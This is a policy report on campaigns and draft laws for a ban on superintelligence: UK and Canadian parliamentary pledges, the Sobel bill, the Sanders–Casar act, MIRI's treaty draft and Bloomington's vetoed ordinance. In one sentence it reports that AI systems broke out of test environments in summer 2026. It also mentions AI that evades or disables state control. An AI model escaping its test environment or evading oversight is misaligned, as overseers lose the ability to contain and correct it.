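# Can subnational and parliamentary pledges build toward an international ban on superintelligence?

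## What would a ban on superintelligence require, and what counts as a pledge?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. In response, scientists, city councillors and members of parliament have been calling for a ban on it since 2025. Hardly any of them have authority over these companies, or over the US and Chinese governments that do. Whether their calls can build toward an international ban depends partly on what the ban would have to contain and partly on what these calls commit anyone to.

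### Superintelligence, frontier AI and the few who could build it

What a ban would forbid depends on how it defines superintelligence, and current definitions differ. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the same statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead uses "most cognitive tasks". Sandweiss (2026) reported in *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that an ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, covered only AI "vastly outperforming any human" that also improves itself autonomously. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the US legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a much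 lower threshold, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that clause may already cover systems in everyday use, which would be much harder to argue from the institute's wording.

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are being developed at a given time, so a frontier model can look ordinary two years later. Superintelligence, if anyone builds it, will most likely develop from frontier AI. A ban therefore has to apply to frontier AI before superintelligence exists.

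Few organisations can work at that level, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Among the leading developers, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. The plausible builders of superintelligence are thus a handful of American companies and, some way behind, a few Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

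### The 2025 statement

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban has no end date, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the two conditions had been met.

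Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, among the signers, along with eight Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, also signed. Other signers include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, former Irish president Mary Robinson and seven former members of Congress. Staff researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, though the institute's list of notable signers includes none of those companies' chief executives. Almost 65,000 people signed in the opening weeks, and the count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition.

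The signers do not all interpret the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI scientist, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Others objected that it had too little detail to be either. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that the statement doesn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. That is a fair defence of the statement as a starting point, but the details still have to be worked out.

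### What a ban has to settle

Any international ban has to specify what it forbids and at what threshold, who must join, how to check compliance, and what happens to violators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a fifteen-article draft that covers all four. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction.

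Article I forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or further train an existing one with more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence.

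Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. DeepSeek used roughly three times that limit to train its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10²⁵ at about 30 as of 2025. The draft would therefore stop training that frontier developers already do routinely.

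A fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers could then train it without telling anyone. Article VIII therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative because a cap on computation alone would let progress continue through better algorithms.

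A ban would need both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, the next contender might catch up in a couple of years. The draft makes the two countries the only initial members of an Executive Council, where each has a veto. Other states would join later, some under pressure from sanctions, but not every state has to. MIRI argues in a separate post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain those outside it. Some of that control lies with states that are not in the race. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds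 the lithography machines TSMC needs.

Checking compliance would mainly mean counting chips, because large clusters of chips are harder to hide than software. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to declared sites open to inspectors, and file a register of the chips there. Intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspectors with access at 24 hours' notice would look for undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Research is even harder to police, since a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. The draft also requires consensus on the Executive Council for a short-notice inspection, so Washington and Beijing could each block inspections of their own sites, where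 they matter most, and leave the other with only its own intelligence to go on.

A state under suspicion has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets any party sabotage, seize or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the country they are in ever joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat is believable against a small country but much less so against the two founding members, because under the current draft a council ruling against either would need that country's own consent, and an air strike would mean attacking a nuclear power.

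Other drafts include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also limits training by computation but leaves the enforcing organisation to later negotiations. None of these drafts is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing. MIRI's shorter *Summary* outlines a gradual route that starts with an American and Chinese promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and then by binding limits. MIRI lists a groundswell of popular support among the things that might prompt governments to act, which is where pledges could matter.

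### From signature to ratification

A pledge is a public promise or call by a person or body that lacks the power to impose the ban it asks for. People and governments can make several kinds of commitments, which differ greatly in weight.

| Form | Whom it binds | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Nobody; the signer risks only some reputation | The signer withdraws or forgets it |
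| Council resolution | Nobody; it records the council's opinion | A later vote, or neglect |
| City ordinance | People and firms within the city limits | Veto, repeal, a court ruling, or preemption (state or national law overrides it) |
| Private member's bill (from a legislator who is not a minister) | Nobody, unless it passes | It lapses for want of time or votes |
| National statute | Everyone in the country's jurisdiction | Repeal, amendment or a court ruling |
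| Treaty signature | The state, which must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime | The state declares that it will not ratify |
| Ratification | The state, in full, once the treaty is in force | Withdrawal, usually after a notice period |

The order reflects how strong each kind of pledge is when complete. A bill still awaiting a vote binds nobody, so it is currently weaker than an ordinance in force, which binds at least one city.

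A statement is no more legally binding when heads of state issue it. In September 2026, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. Neither their call nor Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video makers that calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, obliges anyone to do anything, although heads of state have more power to act on their own statement.

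Bloomington has tried both forms open to a city, a resolution and an ordinance. In June 2026 its council voted 9–0 for the resolution *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in every area. The council then passed an ordinance, but the mayor vetoed it, as Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. The council needed six votes to override her.

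The Sanders–Casar bill is one example of what a national statute could do. If Congress passed it, the bill would allow up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

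Even after ratifying a treaty, a state can leave it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year's. Scher and colleagues note that the United States left its treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Their own draft would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. They found no ready precedent for the condition on chip clusters.

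Whether a commitment counts as a pledge depends on who makes it as well as on its form. An American law against superintelligence would bind the companies that own most of the world's AI chips. If the Canadian parliament passed the same law, it would bind people and firms in Canada but would only be a request to everyone else. Most of those who have committed themselves so far have no more power to stop superintelligence than the Canadian parliament does. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who call for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban, but neither country is a likely place for it to be built. The signers closest to the work are researchers at the AI companies, who can refuse to take part in a training run but cannot cancel it.

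## What have members of parliament promised on superintelligence, and what followed?

Members of parliament have backed requests that range from ordinary regulation to life imprisonment for anyone who builds superintelligence. In the United Kingdom, they have gone through nearly every stage open to them, including signatures, debates, an amendment, a bill, and an answer from the prime minister. Most of this began with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, gave the count of more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers cited in the previous section.

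### What British parliamentarians signed

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

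About three of ControlAI's nine to fifteen employees worked on Parliament. They held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Just under half of the politicians they met who hadn't already backed the campaign signed afterward. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which added perhaps five to ten supporters to the campaign. The campaign therefore grew mostly through private briefings rather than pressure from voters.

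The text they signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is three paragraphs long. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by urging the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not mention a ban or a treaty. The promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep its own commitment.

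A politician could sign this text in good faith and still oppose a prohibition. It only reports what others have said about extinction, so signers don't commit to a view of their own, although lgonza describes the signers as recognising the risk.

Some signatories want more. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who signed, opened a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). According to Parallel Parliament, another peer had urged ministers three weeks earlier to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to champion an agreement banning it worldwide.

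The government revealed little about its plans. A minister told the Lords on 26 January that "we do not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, then suggested a commission on superintelligence like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, before much of the science was possible. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government by describing the work of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, according to the exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

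### The "kill switch" and the Sobel bill

The first attempt to turn signatures into law came on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a clause to a government bill on cyber security. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The clause, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks, and that this threatened large-scale harm to infrastructure, national security or human life.

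This power would have been modest, because it would have applied only to AI already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered a model that a company was still testing in private, and the first superintelligence may well be such a model. The clause mentions superintelligence only in a list of dangers that the minister would have had to cover in a report every six months, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence.

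The clause never came to a vote. Sobel spoke when the Commons debated the cyber security bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments on which MPs voted that day, none of them Sobel's. MPs rejected all three and then passed the bill at third reading without a division.

Sobel introduced his own bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Its parliamentary title seems to be the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Stan (2026) uses that name in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and the voting record in TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) lists the motion as "Artificial Superintelligence". Others, including the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, call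 it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the name ControlAI gave its own draft.

ControlAI wrote the legislation, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). MPs often introduce bills of this kind with little more than a title and a one-sentence description. Stan quotes the description of Sobel's bill as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", which matches the opening of the draft almost exactly. The details below come from that draft, and some may have changed before September.

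ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can subvert, evade or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. An individual who builds such a system, or recklessly risks building one, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the model destroyed.

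The draft also covers AI well short of superintelligence. It names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to make an AI system materially better at any of these without human direction would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Automating AI research would also count, and would be an offence in itself with the same penalties. Several leading companies are openly trying to automate AI research, so the draft would criminalise part of what they do now. Ministers could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

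Britain has somewhat more leverage over superintelligence development than its share of the world's chips suggests. Under the draft, work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its staff could commit an offence there while using chips in the United States. But Google could move the work, and the draft expressly exempts activity carried out wholly abroad.

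The part of the draft most relevant to an international ban is what it would require of the government. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide agreement prohibiting superintelligence, with verification and measures to induce other states to join. The government would also have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. The law couldn't make the United States or China agree, but an annual reporting duty would be harder to ignore than a statement with 125 names on it.

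### The government's answer

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, so this one was very unlikely to pass. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that Britain should still put AI safety on the agenda of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

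On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter asking him to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They wanted Britain to build a "coalition of the willing". Fifteen former ministers signed, as did Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories included members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Stan reported that the government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

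The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories backed a specific prohibition. But fewer people signed it than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. This may be because ControlAI had little time to collect names, or because some who favour regulation are unwilling to support a ban.

The bill was due on 13 November for its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles. The debate did not take place, although the Commons sat that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other private members' bills for second reading but not Sobel's, and does not explain why. Sponsors often postpone a second reading when they have no hope of getting a debate that day, so the bill's absence doesn't necessarily mean that Sobel has given up.

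Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and one of the signatories, has instead tried to get time for a debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced that he would use a debate on the evening of 26 October to ask the government to restrict superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described such a debate as upcoming and the first of its kind, so the October debate may have been postponed.

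Burnham gave a fuller answer on 30 November, in a statement the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

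The compact's four subjects do not include a ban on superintelligence or a limit on training. A company could in principle build superintelligence under the compact as long as it disclosed the risks, let outsiders check its work and kept a human nominally in charge. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That delays binding domestic regulation, the one thing all 125 signatories had asked for.

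The timing is consistent with the campaign having prompted the compact. The letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and he announced eleven weeks later that he would. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, although before May. But nothing public shows that Burnham acted because of the letter, and he had other reasons to act. AI systems had broken out of test environments during the summer, and in September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). In October ministers were already presenting Britain as a world leader on AI rules, while disagreeing about how far the rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Any British prime minister with the G20 chair would probably have wanted an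 AI initiative that year. The campaign may have influenced the compact's language on human control, but it did not obtain the ban.

### How fast the campaign grew

ControlAI's supporters point to its speed. lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political context. For each, they recorded the number of supporters, time taken, staff, and what the campaign asked people to do. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign, and deserves more funding.

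They disclose their ties to ControlAI, which supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They also chose which campaigns to compare, and judged how demanding each campaign's request was and how new its issue was. Readers can check the numbers without relying on those judgements. The numbers look less impressive when only MPs are counted, since MPs decide whether a government survives. A rough count of MPs is possible for six of the nine campaigns.

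| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement for binding AI regulation | about 47 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 1 year | about 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |
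| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | about 50 | about 3 years | about 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus with broad principles | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | about 9 |

ControlAI leads Zero Hour by about two to one when peers and devolved legislators are counted along with MPs. The two are level among MPs alone. lgonza estimates that Zero Hour has one or two staff working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three. The three campaigns missing from the table targeted people other than MPs or didn't report MPs separately. One of them, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months.

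ControlAI's subject was far less familiar than those of Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. When it began, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing 61% support for a referendum. Given that difference, gaining as many MPs per year as Zero Hour is a creditable result, though not a record.

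The campaigns that did change the law also had public pressure behind them. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and assembled a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. No country had a binding national climate law before then, so MPs can be persuaded to support something untried, but voters had to press for the idea first and the government had to adopt it.

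ControlAI is weakest with ministers. lgonza and the co-author found 530 meetings about AI in official records of ministerial meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025, 314 of them at the science and technology department. In that department's AI meetings, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in the period, and none at that department.

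The comparison shows that ControlAI won over backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments, while the companies were talking to ministers, who decide policy. As lgonza acknowledges, these are different kinds of access. The ratio also doesn't prove that companies wrote the government's policy, since ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers.

A signature count measures how many politicians are willing to have their names attached to a position. It doesn't measure how they rank it against jobs or growth, or whether they would defy their party over it. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for an EU referendum against their party's instructions, which gave the prime minister much stronger evidence of their commitment than a list of names would have. ControlAI's signers haven't faced a similar test, because the kill switch amendment didn't come to a vote and the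 Sobel bill hadn't had its second reading by mid-November. A campaign can also lose supporters at an election, as the Conservative Environment Network did in 2024, when it fell from over 130 MPs to 49. ControlAI is better protected against that because its supporters come from every large party.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has also used the method abroad. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In a June 2026 statement, Canadian lawmakers called for a prohibition, which goes further than the regulation British lawmakers called for in theirs. Miotti's combined total for the two countries therefore counts two different promises together, and the Canadian signers are the better measure of support for a ban. Work in Germany is at an earlier stage.

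In the United States, where a law would matter most, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with a little over one full-time employee. A bill to ban superintelligence was introduced there in September 2026, days after Sobel's, but it is unclear whether ControlAI's briefings contributed to the American bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers both the British and American efforts.

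Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The ban would be permanent. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

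The pause would have a practical effect before the ban did, because nobody has yet announced a superintelligence. It would stop American companies' frontier development from the moment the law took effect until the government had set up a department.

Sanders presents the bill as a way to make companies keep their own promises. His office cites past commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a ban would be a positive change.

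Congress hasn't passed the Sanders-Casar bill, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass under a Republican majority that couldn't agree on much milder AI rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Both sponsors are on the left, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as a progressive initiative, although the 2025 statement on superintelligence also drew signatures from the populist right. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

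### Public opinion on a ban

Sanders seems to want to influence elections as much as Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. That strategy relies on voters wanting a ban, and how many say they do depends heavily on how the poll question is worded.

In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI about several possible laws. Sixty per cent favoured banning "smarter-than-human" AI, 75% favoured prohibiting AI that can escape its environment, and 87% favoured making developers prove their systems safe before release. The safety requirement drew 27 points more support than the outright ban and, unlike the ban, would let companies continue if they could meet the standard. The statement that British parliamentarians signed and the bill that ControlAI wrote differ in the same way.

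A Future of Life Institute survey published in October 2025 found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want superintelligence soon but carefully tested and people who never want it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, so the public is clearly uneasy, but that is far from majority support for a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

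Campaigners commissioned both polls, and both predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have hardened opinion. People also tend to support a restriction more when the question leaves out its downsides. A poll that mentioned lost medical advances, or China carrying on alone, might well find less support.

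## What can cities and US states do about superintelligence?

Bloomington, Indiana, is a university city of about 80,000 people, far from where companies build frontier AI. Its council has nevertheless taken up the subject three times since 2023, each time at the urging of councillor Dave Rollo. One resolution failed, another passed unanimously, and the mayor vetoed an ordinance.

### From a failed resolution to a unanimous one

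Rollo's first attempt, Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution 23-13* (2023), called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence until someone could guarantee that it "aligns with human values and well-being". The resolution would have had no legal effect. The city clerk would have sent copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and President Biden.

Even that met resistance. About six hours before the meeting, councillors got an email relaying Indiana University's worries about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding", according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The university didn't specify the impacts, and the vice provost it sent to the meeting didn't speak. The head of the local economic development corporation wanted the city to work with the university's AI researchers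 instead of calling for a moratorium. John Fernandez, a former mayor, wrote that he was "not sure this resolution sends a very good message".

Rollo's colleagues mostly accepted that the concerns about AI were legitimate, but Steve Volan doubted that the state would act on a resolution its own flagship university opposed. After an hour of discussion, Rollo saw that he probably lacked a majority and withdrew the resolution. It is hard to see how a symbolic resolution could have cost the university any research money, but a city's big employers may still object to one if they think it makes the city look hostile to technology.

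Three years later, Bloomington City Council passed a very similar text, Resolution 2026-10, by 9–0 on 10 June 2026. It urges elected officials at every level to learn about AI's hazards, and calls on other local governments to help raise awareness and develop "shared democratic safeguards". Most of its requests go to Indiana's representatives in Washington, and none go to AI companies. It asks the representatives to investigate the threat, impose a moratorium on artificial general intelligence unless its safety is guaranteed, and work for international agreements so that the same rules apply everywhere. It also asks them to consider whether such a system "could be controlled by much less intelligent beings, such as humans".

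Nobody can guarantee that a new technology poses no risk of extinction, so a moratorium that required such a guarantee would probably never end. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is easier to satisfy because it requires only broad scientific consensus and public support.

Since 2023, AI had become far more capable, and Isak Asare, an Indiana University specialist in technology policy, had gone from council candidate to council president. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reported that Rollo had also contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers work on AI safety. It's hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but contacting the university beforehand was an obvious response to what had gone wrong the first time.

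The resolution's evidence comes largely from news articles and open letters, and it dates the 2025 statement a month too early. A congressional aide would learn little about AI from it, but would learn that nine local politicians in Indiana were willing to vote for a moratorium, which is useful political information if enough other councils do the same.

### A ban inside the city limits

The ordinance went further by prohibiting the distribution and deployment of superintelligence in Bloomington. The council passed it 7–0 on 4 November 2026, with two members absent. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a temporary measure to fill the gap left by state and federal law. The city could seek civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor.

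The ordinance's definition is narrow, covering only systems that both improve themselves and vastly outperform any human. Askins reported that Rollo described self-improvement as AI upgrading its underlying technology without continuous human supervision. The ordinance bans distributing and deploying such systems, but an international ban would have to stop companies from developing them.

The draft included a clause that would have required 95% of voters to approve a repeal, which fits badly with a temporary measure. A council also can't normally bind its successors in that way. Before the final vote, the council adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance and partly to reassure people that it wouldn't affect ordinary AI users.

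Enforcement would have been difficult even so. Smith (2026) wrote in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*, published on the conservative site RedState, that the ban included access through browsers and apps. If a California company ran a superintelligence on computers in Texas and sold access online, Bloomington could demand that it block local customers. The company might agree, since it would lose very little business. Residents could get around the block with software that disguises their location, and the city could catch them only by monitoring what they do online. Neither the block nor the monitoring would make Bloomington safer, because a system able to overpower governments would be just as dangerous if it ran in Texas.

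The penalties are small too. Indiana law generally caps fines under a city ordinance at $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for later ones, and a city can't imprison anyone for breaking its ordinances. ControlAI's draft bill for the British Parliament would allow fines thousands of times larger.

Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign the ordinance. An Indiana mayor has ten days to approve or veto an ordinance, and doing neither counts as a veto. In her statement, printed in full in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations, what authority it had to regulate them and what enforcement would involve. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling", because Bloomington had recently strengthened its protections against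 government surveillance. She also warned against discouraging researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city.

Thomson's economic argument is the weaker one. Rollo had said the evening before that the banned technology "is emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU", and the definition supports this, though an investor may read only the headline. Her questions about enforcement are much harder to answer, and they explain why she could reject the ordinance after apparently signing the June resolution. The resolution only asked Congress to act, while the ordinance would have given her staff a law to enforce.

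Rollo told Askins he was optimistic about agreeing on a version Thomson would sign. The council's first chance to override her veto was its 2 December meeting. Seven members had supported the ordinance in November and an override needs six, but it is unclear whether the council attempted one. An override would put the ordinance into effect but would not make it easier to enforce.

The ordinance's supporters wanted other cities and higher levels of government to copy it. Sandweiss reported this aim under a headline about people mocking the ban. Thomson refused to sign the ordinance but credited it with helping to advance a "national conversation". It attracted attention outside Indiana, but it is unclear whether any other city has passed a similar ban. Unless one does, that attention will probably remain the ordinance's main result.

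### Land, electricity and water

Cities have much firmer control over the buildings that AI needs. Training a frontier model takes data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts, and their owners need land, building permits, a grid connection and often large amounts of water. A council that sets zoning rules can refuse some of these, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at a building, without having to define intelligence or monitor anyone's browsing.

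Lansing, the capital of Michigan, has used this power. The City of Lansing's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance # 1359* (2026) announced a temporary moratorium on new data centres from 28 July 2026. Lansing also owns its electricity and water utility, which gives it more influence over a proposed data centre than most cities have. Bloomington runs its own water system but relies on Duke Energy, a state-regulated private company, for electricity.

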